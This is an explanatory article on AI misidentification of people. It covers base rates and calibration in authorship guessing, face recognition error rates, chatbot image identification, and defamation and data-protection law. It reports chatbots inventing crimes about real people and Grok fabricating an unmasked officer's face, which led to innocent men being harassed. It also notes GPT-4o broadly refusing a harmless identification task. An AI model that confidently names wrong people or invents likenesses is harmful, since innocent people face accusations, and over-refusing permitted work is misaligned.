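Lermen and colleagues did include people with no match in a later test, which used a different system to link accounts instead of naming people. They split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, with a gap of a year between them, and had the system match the earlier parts to 10,000 later ones. About 5,000 users had a later part in the pool, and about 5,000 others did not. The researchers could then calculate precision for any mix of the two groups:

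precision = s × R ÷ [s × R + s × W + (1 − s) × N]

In the formula, s is the share of people who have a match. Of those people, the system matches a share R to the right person and a share W to the wrong one. N is the share of people without a match whom the system matches to somebody anyway. With s at 0.1, R at 0.67, and W and N both at 0.074, the formula gives the 47% in the first example.

The system also scored its matches, so the researchers could require a higher score as true matches became rarer. This kept precision at 90% but lowered recall. They report that even when only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system found at least 9% of those matches.

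That figure depends on an error rate too low for the test to measure. Among ten million people, 1,000 would have a match, and the system would find 90 of them. For 90% precision, it could make only ten wrong matches, or one per million people. The test included about 5,000 unmatched people, so even if the researchers saw no wrong matches at a strict threshold, they couldn't tell a rate of one in a million from one in 10,000. At one in 10,000, there would be about 1,000 wrong matches for the 90 right ones, and precision would be 8%. The estimate is much more reliable when one person in ten has a match, because even one error per 5,000 unmatched people would add only about two wrong matches for every 90 right ones.

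A larger pool of candidates makes the task harder even when everyone has a match. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Extending the trend to a million candidates gives about 45%. A similar projection for the Reddit test gives about 35%, though the researchers warn that it is a coarse extrapolation.

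These declines look gentle partly because the researchers knew the right answers and could set the threshold for each pool to hold precision constant. Someone investigating real anonymous accounts wouldn't know where to set it. If they kept a threshold that had worked on a small pool, some of the added difficulty of a larger pool would show up as wrong names instead of lower recall.

### Why good calibration may not last

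The same change in the mix can spoil a model's calibration. Suppose a tester tries a model on 1,000 texts, half by people it could recognise and half by strangers. The model gives 200 names with 80% confidence, and 160 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If all 40 wrong names are for strangers' texts, then 8% of those texts get a confident wrong name.

Now a school uses the model on 1,000 essays, only 100 of which are by people the model could recognise. At the same rates as before, it will state 80% confidence for 32 right names and 72 wrong ones. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, but only 31% of the names it gives with 80% confidence are now right.

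Anyone who knew both mixes could correct the figure with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

The old odds were 4:1. The prior odds that a text was by a recognisable person have fallen ninefold, from 1:1 to 1:9, so the new odds are 4:9, or 31%. The correction works only if the model treats recognisable people and strangers as it did in the test. In practice, nobody can be sure how many of the possible authors a model could recognise.

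Fable 5.2's good record on public texts might not hold on other collections, for the same reason. Per 1,000 answers, it gave about 250 names with at least 25% confidence, of which 217 were right and 33 were wrong. If a new collection had a tenth as many texts that it could attribute, and confident wrong names stayed as common, it would give about 22 right names and 33 wrong ones. The share that were right would fall from 87% to about 40%. Fable might avoid this by stating very low confidence on texts by people it doesn't know, but Desai and colleagues don't report its confidence on those texts separately.

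The opposite error is also possible. A model tested mostly on strangers' writing may look overconfident on those texts and underconfident on the work of well-known authors. Fable's underconfidence in the tests so far may therefore partly reflect the texts the researchers chose.

### What a list of candidates does

A list of candidates changes the prior more than any of these shifts, because it sets everyone else's probability to zero. Desai and colleagues tested this on 2,000 of the private ICML reviews. They gave Fable the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and told it that each review's author had to be one of them. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%.

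Accuracy is even higher for people on the list. Reviewers could opt out of the public list, and those who wrote about 318 of the 2,000 reviews were missing from it, so the best possible accuracy was 84.1%. If Fable followed its instructions, it named the right reviewer for about 1,522 of the remaining 1,682 reviews, or 90%.

For the other 318 reviews, any name from the list was wrong. Desai and colleagues don't report what Fable answered in those cases or how confident it was. If it always chose someone from the list, these reviews produced two-thirds of its 478 wrong names, although they made up only 16% of all reviews. People who had stayed on the list would then have been credited or blamed for reviews written by colleagues who had opted out.

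The benefit of a list therefore depends on how likely it is to contain the author. If Fable remained 90% accurate on listed people and always gave a name, its overall accuracy would fall to 45% with a list that covered half of the authors, below its accuracy with no list. If the list covered a tenth of them, its accuracy would be 9%.

An employer trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint might give a chatbot a list of current staff. If a former employee wrote the complaint, the chatbot would probably still name someone on the list.

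## Do models make the same mistakes when they identify people in images?

When a police officer searches a database of faces, the right person may not be in it, just as the right person may not be on an employer's list of staff. Face recognition software and chatbots can both name the person in a photograph. Face recognition software compares the face with a gallery, which is a collection of photographs of known people, and scores each comparison. A chatbot that accepts images has no gallery, so it relies on what it learned in training and can also use clues such as a caption, a uniform or the place where the picture was taken.

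Government scientists have measured the errors of face recognition software for years. For chatbots, there is much less evidence on photographs than on text. No one seems to have run an image version of the test by Desai and colleagues, in which chatbots would name the people in thousands of pictures without a list of candidates and state their confidence in each name.

### How a face search works

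Face recognition software finds the face in a photograph and turns it into a list of numbers called a template. Comparing two templates gives a similarity score, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests this software. In his June talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) describes two ways to run a search. In one, the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the right person is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong, so Grother gives the false alarm rate in that situation as 100%. Someone then has to notice that none of the candidates fits.

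In the other, the software returns only faces that score above the threshold, so it can abstain by returning nobody. But the investigator may be able to override this by lowering the threshold. In Grother's example of a search with Clearview AI's software, a threshold of 45 returns nobody, while a threshold of 42 returns two "leads", with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

The best algorithms are very good at finding someone who is in the gallery. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it using other photographs of himself. Recent algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was a side view taken ten years later. This test used pictures of only one man, so it shows what the software can do but doesn't give an error rate.

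### Ten times the gallery, ten times the false matches

Even a tiny false match rate adds up when the software makes millions of comparisons. If the person in the photograph is not in the gallery, the search gives a false match unless every single comparison stays below the threshold:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^(gallery size)

When the result is small, it roughly equals the false match rate multiplied by the gallery size. Grother applies this to a casino that checks its visitors against a gallery of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so a day with 10,000 visitors produces about five false matches. If two real cheats came in that day and the software recognised both, five of its seven alarms would be wrong.

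The next table keeps the same false match rate and makes the gallery larger.

| People in the gallery | Chance that a search for someone not in it gives a false match | False alarms in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 500,000 | 39% | about 3,900 |
| 12 million | over 99.99% | nearly 10,000 |

The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the gallery grows, but this misses more true matches. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* reports that a significant minority of search algorithms do more than compare the photograph with each face in turn, and that some of these depart from the formula by keeping the rate of false matches roughly constant whatever the size of the gallery.

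The formula also assumes that the gallery contains only strangers and that the photographs are good. Twins and siblings score much higher than strangers. Poor photographs can raise scores too. Grother shows a face only 32 by 24 pixels that scores highly against a photograph of someone else. A blurred security-camera still is therefore more likely to produce a false match than the passport-style portraits on which NIST measures many of its error rates.

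### Who gets the false matches

False matches are much more common in some groups than in others. For one algorithm in Grother's talk, about one in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery falsely matched another East Asian woman. At the same threshold, the equivalent rate for East European men was about one in 1,300.

The make-up of the gallery also affects the number of false matches. Grother gives a simplified example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the smaller group, one in ten million within the larger group, and zero between the groups. If operators search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom are in the gallery, they will get about 200 false matches in the smaller group and eight in the larger one.

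Better photography would not remove these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches happen mainly because two faces look alike, even in pristine pictures, and that the rates can differ when a group is under-represented in an algorithm's training images. Grother observed that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation.

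The differences also depend on the algorithm. In a 2019 study, NIST searched an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots and found more false matches for African American women. But Price (2019) notes in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that some algorithms did not show this pattern in searches, and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. A police force or shop could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing its software carefully.

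### From a match to an arrest

Police departments often say that a face match is only a lead. In Florence, Kentucky, a man spent time in jail after officers arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. His lawsuit accuses the detective of relying on face recognition alone to identify him, which it says the department's own policy did not allow. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November to dismiss the case.

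Comparing the two photographs is a weaker check on a match than a detective might expect. The software picked this face out of the whole gallery because it resembles the suspect, so the detective will probably see a resemblance even if the match is false. Grother also points out that people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and that algorithms do far better. Evidence of a different kind, such as where the man was when the fraud took place, is a much better check because the software did not use it to select him.

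CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. That count covers only known cases. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches police ran, how many led to arrests, and how many people were wrongly arrested without anyone finding out why.

### Asking a chatbot who is in the picture

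General models have done poorly on some very famous faces. *VLMs Need Words* (April 2026) showed InternVL3.5-14B, a fairly small, openly released model, four photographs each of five celebrities and asked who was in them. The table counts the answers listed in the paper.

| Person in the photographs | Right name | Wrong name | "IDK" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump | 4 | 0 | 0 |
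| Cristiano Ronaldo | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lionel Messi | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| J-Hope, of the band BTS | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The model gave 18 names, and nine were right, so its precision was 50% and its recall 45%. It abstained twice, although the prompt told it to reply with only a name. Most of the wrong names belonged to other celebrities, and several were plausible mistakes. The model identified Messi as Ronaldo, another footballer, in two pictures, and J-Hope as Jungkook, a member of the same band, in one.

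The test can't establish that this is fame bias, although it looks like it. Everyone in the pictures was famous, and the actor Chris Hemsworth, whom the model named in one picture of Messi, is hardly better known than Messi. The larger risk is that a model will give a celebrity's name to a stranger who looks a little like the celebrity. Measuring that would require photographs of people the model has no way to identify. Twenty pictures and one model are also too few to say much about chatbots in general.

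Many tests of face identification avoid the problem by using a closed set of names. *FaceXBench* (2025) shows a picture, asks "What is the name of this celebrity?" and offers four names. A model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time, and the wording of the question reveals that the person is famous. A model could do well on such questions and still mistake every stranger for a celebrity. *MultiPriv* (2025) also has models match a face to one of a few listed names, though it counts refusals separately from wrong answers.

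*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025) runs general models through the tests used for face recognition software and concludes that their limitations are an obstacle to using them for face recognition. But deciding whether two photographs show the same person is closer to verification than to naming someone from a single picture, and a model could be bad at one and good at the other.

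### Models that refuse

Evidence is also scarce because some of the leading models decline to name people in pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick on identifying people, but left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 because both refuse.

Refusals to identify people can be very broad. *MMPB* (2025) tests whether a model can recognise a person whom the user has just introduced with a labelled picture. GPT-4o sometimes answered "Unknown", although it needed no outside knowledge. Its explanation was that developers train models to avoid identifying faces because of privacy law. That may well be true, but a model's account of its own training is weak evidence of what the company decided. *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025) reports that Phi-3-Vision, an older Microsoft model, was of little use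 on pictures of celebrities because of a policy of blocking human faces.

Outside researchers observed these behaviors in particular model versions. Their findings don't establish each developer's current rules, or whether a model that won't identify someone from their face will still name a politician from a caption or a footballer from a shirt number.

Claude Opus 4.6 would not say who was in a photograph, but its successor, Opus 5.5, guessed an author for nearly every text that Desai and colleagues gave it. A wrong name can harm someone in either case. Refusal prevents wrong names as well as right ones, but it also keeps outsiders from learning how often the model would have been wrong, or whether its confidence would have matched its accuracy.

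### When the surroundings supply the name

A chatbot can name a person in an image without recognising their face. A man giving a speech behind the seal of the US president is probably the president, and the chatbot should use that clue, just as it should consider how much a columnist writes when guessing who wrote a text. But it can name the wrong person if the clue is wrong and it doesn't check it against the picture.

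*Mandela-Bench* (2026) tests this with altered versions of famous photographs. When the researchers replaced or erased a person, models still named the one they remembered from the original. Recognising a photograph seems to have made the models worse at seeing who was in it. Across the 24 models that recognised enough of the pictures, the odds of noticing a change to a person were about 35% lower when the model had recognised the photograph. The researchers found no clear link between recognition and noticing other kinds of change.

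Captions had a strong effect too. When the researchers gave two commercial models a famous picture with a caption that named the wrong event, the models accepted the caption's event in 81% and 84% of their answers. The false event was from the same field and within 15 years of the real one, but it took place elsewhere and involved none of the same people. The false captions concerned events, so these figures don't measure how often a model would accept a false name for a person. They do suggest caution about asking a chatbot to confirm an identification, because a question like "Is this my neighbour?" suggests an answer, as a caption does.

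Journalists have documented several such mistakes by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, whose users often ask it about pictures in the news. In 2025 it wrongly identified a photograph of a starving child, taken in Gaza that July, as one from Yemen in 2016. Internet users then accused the French newspaper *Libération* of manipulation for publishing the picture. AFP's *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025) reports that Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also misidentified a photograph from Gaza, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

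Grok made false claims about another picture of a girl in Gaza. AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* looked through news photographs of Yazidi refugees from 2014 and found none that matched. The closest was a picture of a Yazidi girl with "a vague resemblance" to the girl in Gaza. That resemblance was almost worthless as evidence, because a great many children in news photographs would look that much alike.

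Those errors were more about where and when someone took a picture than who was in it. The closest thing to fame bias is a September 2025 report that Grok had identified the political commentators Charlie Kirk and Candace Owens as the film stars Tom Holland and Zendaya. The Express Tribune's *From politics to pop culture* (2025) attributes the mistake to images or text prompts, so it isn't certain that Grok was judging faces. Kirk and Owens were also well known. People share mistakes like this because they are funny, and nobody posts the thousands of ordinary answers needed to work out how common the mistakes are.

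### The face that Grok invented

The most serious recent case involved a different kind of error. On 7 January 2026, a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. No camera had recorded the officer without his mask, but users of X asked Grok to "unmask" him in stills from a video, and pictures of a bare-faced man soon spread. Lead Stories (2026) confirmed that Grok had made the pictures from screenshots in which the officer was wearing a mask.

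A name began to circulate with the picture, and people targeted at least two men with that name. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and woke to find his Facebook page under attack. The other was the publisher of a Minnesota newspaper. Neither had anything to do with the shooting, and the gun shop owner told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota (Tuquero, 2026, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*). News organisations later identified the officer, who had a different name.

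The reports don't show that Grok supplied the false name, and NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) says its origin was unclear. On the available evidence, Grok generated a fake face and people attached a name to it. A test of how accurately chatbots name people would not detect this failure, and a rule against naming anyone would not prevent it, because Grok only had to agree to generate an image.

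Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that with half of the face hidden, neither AI nor any other technique could accurately reconstruct it. *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* (Goldin, 2026) reports that Farid had found such reconstruction unreliable even under much better conditions. He warned NPR by email that an enhanced picture can be sharp and still be useless for identifying anyone.

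Resemblance to the invented part of the face has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a man whose mouth and jaw matched Grok's picture was hardly more likely to be the officer than a man whose mouth and jaw did not. If one man in 100,000 looked very much like the picture, there would also be more than 1,000 such men in the United States. Running the picture through face recognition software would make things worse, because a search set to return the eight most similar faces would return eight real people even if none of them was the officer.

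Image generators can also invent a face when a user gives them only a name. *NAMESAKES* (2026) collected 1,269 names from Wikipedia, ranging from world-famous to fairly obscure, to study which faces the generators had memorised. Fame, measured by page views, correlated with memorisation at 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model. For an obscure name, the generator is likely to make up a face, and a user who doesn't know the person can't tell it from a real likeness.

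People misidentified others after the Minneapolis shooting without AI. Social media users shared genuine photographs of two other women as pictures of the victim, Good, and claimed that a man with a Nazi tattoo, filmed two days earlier, was the officer. One of the women had appeared with Good in a university's 2020 post about the winners of a poetry prize. Her photograph came first in the post and had her name under it.

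## Who is harmed by a wrong name, and who is legally responsible?

The gun shop owner in Missouri had no obvious person or company to sue, because Grok had supplied only the face and it was unclear where the name came from. The law is even less settled when a chatbot supplies the wrong name itself. No court appears to have ruled on a model's wrong guess about who wrote a text.

### Three different wrongs

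Chatbots sometimes credit people with words they didn't write. K.J. Parker lost nothing when ChatGPT attributed part of Piper's draft novel to him, but the same mistake about a racist essay or a leaked memo could get someone fired. If the text is good, its real author loses the credit. British copyright law gives people a right not to be falsely named as the author of a literary work. It mainly restricts people who issue copies to the public, so a chatbot's private answer probably wouldn't infringe it.

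A chatbot can name the wrong person as responsible for an anonymous act, such as a shooting or a theft. That person may face threats, a police visit or the loss of their job over something they know nothing about. When the act is a piece of writing, such as a threatening letter, naming the wrong author is also a false accusation.

In other false answers, the chatbot names the right person but invents misconduct by them. The user gives a name and asks about that person, rather than giving a text or picture and asking for a name. Most known disputes are of this kind.

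| Dispute | False claim | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Settlement, August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state had sued a solar company over its sales practices | Return to state court, January 2026 |
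| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Various claims about the publishers | Preliminary injunction against Google, May 2026; Google plans to appeal |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refuses to dismiss the case, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Judge lets part of the case proceed, September 2026; amended complaint, October |

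Some of these cases come close to mistaken identity. In the Munich case, Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports James Keene's allegation that AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, said he was serving life for the murders of three women. Keene had gone into a prison as an informant to draw a confession from a suspected serial killer. The suspect was serving a life sentence, so the system may have confused the two men.

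In a similar case in 2025, a Sydney newspaper designer illustrated an article about an old child murder, and an AI summary then named the designer as the alleged murderer (UTS, 2026). Chatbots have also described an Australian mayor as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose, and a German court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. In each case, the person's name appeared in accounts of a crime, and the system misstated their role in it. A sensible prior would have helped, since people who report on crimes or illustrate articles about them have almost never committed those crimes.

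### "Probably X, 30%"

American defamation law varies by state, but a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at fault in doing so. Some states also require proof of actual harm. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Delaware judge Meghan Adams lists the state's elements as a defamatory statement, its publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury.

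Suppose an employer pastes an anonymous threatening letter into a chatbot and asks who wrote it. The chatbot answers "probably X, 30%". X is an employee who had nothing to do with the letter. The answer refers to X and has reached a third party, the employer. If X had typed in the letter and nobody else had seen the answer, there would be no publication and no claim.

Whether the statement is defamatory depends on what the letter says. Falsely saying that X wrote threats can be defamatory because writing threats is disgraceful. But if the letter were an honest report of fraud, X might have no claim, even if the employer fired X over it. English and American courts have held that falsely calling someone an informer is not defamatory, because decent people don't think less of a person who reports a crime. Employees wrongly suspected of whistleblowing could therefore be badly harmed and have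 to rely on employment law for a remedy.

If a chatbot wrongly guesses who wrote a letter and answers "probably X, 30%", the percentage taken literally means that X probably did not write it, which is true. Adding "probably" or "in my opinion" doesn't settle whether the answer states a fact, though. The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies false facts. A bare guess with a low percentage looks like speculation. But if the chatbot adds that X used the same odd phrase in a blog post, and no such post exists, that claim is a false statement of fact, and the percentage doesn't excuse it.

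English judges distinguish between claims that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate them. Any of the three can be defamatory. "Probably X, 30%" would most naturally mean that there are reasonable grounds to suspect X, and a defendant who relied on truth would have to prove those grounds existed.

A reader's belief matters more in some states than in others. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) quotes Georgia's test, which is whether people could reasonably understand the statement as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Adams explains that a plaintiff in Delaware doesn't have to show that the recipient believed the statement.

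How much a reasonable reader should believe a name also depends on which model gave it. In tests by Desai and colleagues, when the models gave a name with at least 25% confidence, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time and DeepSeek's model 7%. An employer who knew Fable's record could reasonably treat its "30%" as close to an accusation, while the same figure from DeepSeek's model would mean almost nothing. A court that took the percentage at face value would underestimate how believable Fable's name was and overestimate DeepSeek's.

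Finally, X would have to show that a person was at fault. No employee of the AI company chose X's name or saw the answer before the employer did, so X would have to find the fault earlier, for instance in a decision to let the chatbot name people without testing how often it named the wrong ones.

### Why it matters who gets the wrong name

Private people who sue for defamation usually have to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Public figures have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this "actual malice", though it has nothing to do with spite. The Supreme Court justified the difference partly by saying that public figures can respond through the media and have usually sought attention.

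If models wrongly name mostly celebrities, most of the people named would have to meet the harder test. A novelist wrongly named as the author of a vile essay would have to show that responsible people at the AI company knew the name was false or seriously doubted it, but those people would normally never have heard of the essay. Fame bias would therefore lead models to wrongly name the people with the weakest legal claims, though also those best able to get a denial noticed.

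However, models also recognise scientists and busy Reddit users, who are rarely public figures in law. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a scientist with federal research grants did not become a public figure merely because a senator had mocked his work. Such a person, if wrongly named by a model, would usually need to prove only negligence.

Measured error rates might help even a public figure prove recklessness, which can mean publishing something despite a high degree of awareness that it is probably false. DeepSeek's model was right on about 5% of the public texts, so a developer who knew of such a record and changed nothing would know that any name the model gave was probably wrong. The plaintiff's case would be weak if the model stated 5% confidence, because the reader would share that doubt. It would be stronger if the model stated 80%, because the developer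 would have let the model present names as very likely correct despite having reason to distrust them. Nobody seems to have tried this argument in court, and a plaintiff would still have to show which people at the company knew the figures.

### How OpenAI won

A Georgia court issued the first American judgment on a chatbot's false statements. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, but after more requests it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. ABA Journal reports that the journalist established this within about an hour and a half and never published the claim.

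OpenAI first argued that there had been no publication. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is "a private drafting tool" whose users own the output and are responsible for it. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 and gave no detailed reasons. The argument is weak when a user asks for a name, because someone asking who wrote a letter isn't drafting anything, and terms of use between the user and OpenAI can't bind the person named.

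In May 2025 Cason gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the reasoning at length:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen ChatGPT make things up before, it had warned him repeatedly, and the lawsuit was more recent than its training data.
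- Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he didn't rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading". Cason rejected the argument that releasing a product known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because OpenAI would then be liable however careful it was. As a public figure, Walters also needed to prove actual malice and could not.
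- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. He had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages.

Goldman, a law professor, considers the case so poor that others can learn little from it. He also points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that a judge would use to decide whether it had been careful enough. Smaller developers may struggle to meet that standard.

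The ruling on warnings has attracted the most criticism. Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his complaint that libel law would be very different if disclaimers were enough. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to defend as people trust chatbots more.

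Warnings deserve even less weight when a chatbot names an author. The journalist could check ChatGPT's summary against the real lawsuit, but an employer who asks who wrote an anonymous letter has no such document to check the answer against. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes also appears with every name, right or wrong, so it doesn't help anyone tell which names are wrong.

### Suits that began with a complaint to the company

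Later plaintiffs have tried to avoid Walters's difficulties by showing that they told the company about the problem. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over outputs from its chatbot stating that he had taken part in the attack on the Capitol. They settled that August, and he went on to advise Meta on political bias in AI. He sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 false outputs between 14 August and 17 October, including accusations of rape and stalking and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. He says he wrote to Google twice before the first of these outputs, on 31 July and 12 August.

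Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs, that its warnings would have stopped any reasonable person from relying on the outputs, and that he had shown neither actual malice nor damage. Adams rejected all of these arguments in July 2026, but only for this early stage, when Delaware judges ask whether a claim could succeed, not whether it is likely to. She would not decide what effect the warnings had without evidence of who was shown which ones. She distinguished the Georgia case because the judge there had ruled after the parties gathered evidence, and because Starbuck said he had alerted Google beforehand.

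Parts of his case may not survive the next stage. The claims that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him and that engineers had deliberately biased the chatbot against him both come from Google's own chatbot. Chatbots don't normally have access to other users' conversations, and a model's account of its own training is poor evidence, although Adams thought the system might be able to examine its own programming and report truthfully. It is also hard for him to rely on the chatbot's statements when his complaint is that it makes things up.

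Keene makes a similar argument about notice. He says he complained to Google in May and June 2025 and received a private apology, yet the false statements continued until late September 2026. The judge is treating him as a limited-purpose public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports that Google had argued ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers. The judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer appeared at all.

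Notifying the company would help less with a wrong guess about authorship than with a false biography. A company that learns of a false biography can ask its system the same question and check the answer. But if X complains that a chatbot wrongly named X as the author of a letter, the next user will paste in a different letter. The company could stop the chatbot from ever naming X as an author, but that would also block correct answers. X may never hear about the wrong guesses, since they appear in other people's private chats, and asking again may not reproduce them.

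Wolf River Electric's suit could produce a more useful precedent for private people. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. Some said they had read on Google about a state lawsuit against it, but the state had never sued. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, notes that the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of tangible losses, including one cancelled contract worth $150,000. If it is a private figure, it would need to prove only negligence. So far the parties have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge found Google had tried too late to move it to federal court, after a letter had claimed more than $24 million in damages.

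Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, has played little part as a defence in these cases. Chatbots generate their own sentences, and in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why the section doesn't protect such output. Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's suit.

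### A German injunction and an English hurdle

A Munich court has gone further than any American court in treating AI output as the company's own speech. On 28 May 2026, it issued a preliminary injunction that prohibits Google from repeating specific false claims about the two publishers, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. European courts have generally treated search engines as intermediaries that display other people's content, but this court treated the AI Overviews as Google's own words, according to the headline of Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). It also held that an algorithm's statements don't have the free-speech protection of a person's opinions, Security Management reports. That could matter for guesses about authorship, because a company could not then defend a wrong name as the chatbot's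 opinion.

The publishers didn't have to prove fault, the issue on which Walters lost, because German law doesn't require it for an injunction of this kind. The injunction only forbids Google to repeat particular claims, so it is of limited use against a wrong guess about an author that is never repeated. The ruling is also provisional, and *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google will appeal.

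In England and Wales, a claimant must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Tedone thinks this would be hard to prove if only one person saw the output and didn't believe it. The letter to the employer is different, because a single reader who decides whether X keeps a job can do serious harm. Tedone also considers it unsettled who, if anyone, counts as the publisher of a chatbot's answer.

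### The accuracy principle

European data-protection law lets people seek a remedy without showing that the error was published or hurt their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that process personal data to keep it accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can demand a correction, complain to a regulator, or sue for compensation if a breach has harmed them. Regulators can order changes and impose fines.

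The privacy group noyb used this principle in a March 2025 complaint to Norway's data-protection authority. A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. All of that was invented, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, which would make the story more believable to anyone who knew him.

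A defamation claim would have been difficult, because Holmen had asked the question himself and could not easily show that anyone else had seen the answer. A complaint under the GDPR did not require him to show this. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust its model and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called him a murderer, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model. In an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, noyb said OpenAI had told the person it could block the information but not correct it.

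Warnings are a weaker defence under European data-protection law than they were in Georgia. In 2024 a task force of data-protection authorities examined ChatGPT and concluded that telling users that it is unreliable helps prevent misunderstandings but is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

Holmen's complaint concerns invented misconduct, and the accuracy principle is harder to apply to a guess. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data, so "probably X, 30%" is almost certainly data about X. It is less clear whether the guess is inaccurate if X didn't write the letter, because the model gave X only as a possibility. Britain's data-protection regulator advises organisations to record an AI system's inferences as statistically informed guesses rather than facts. On that approach, a well-calibrated 30% could be accurate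 even if X didn't write the letter, while a 90% would be inaccurate even if X did, if the model's 90% guesses are right only half the time. Calibration would then be a legal duty, though no regulator seems to have decided a case on this basis.

### The person who repeats the name

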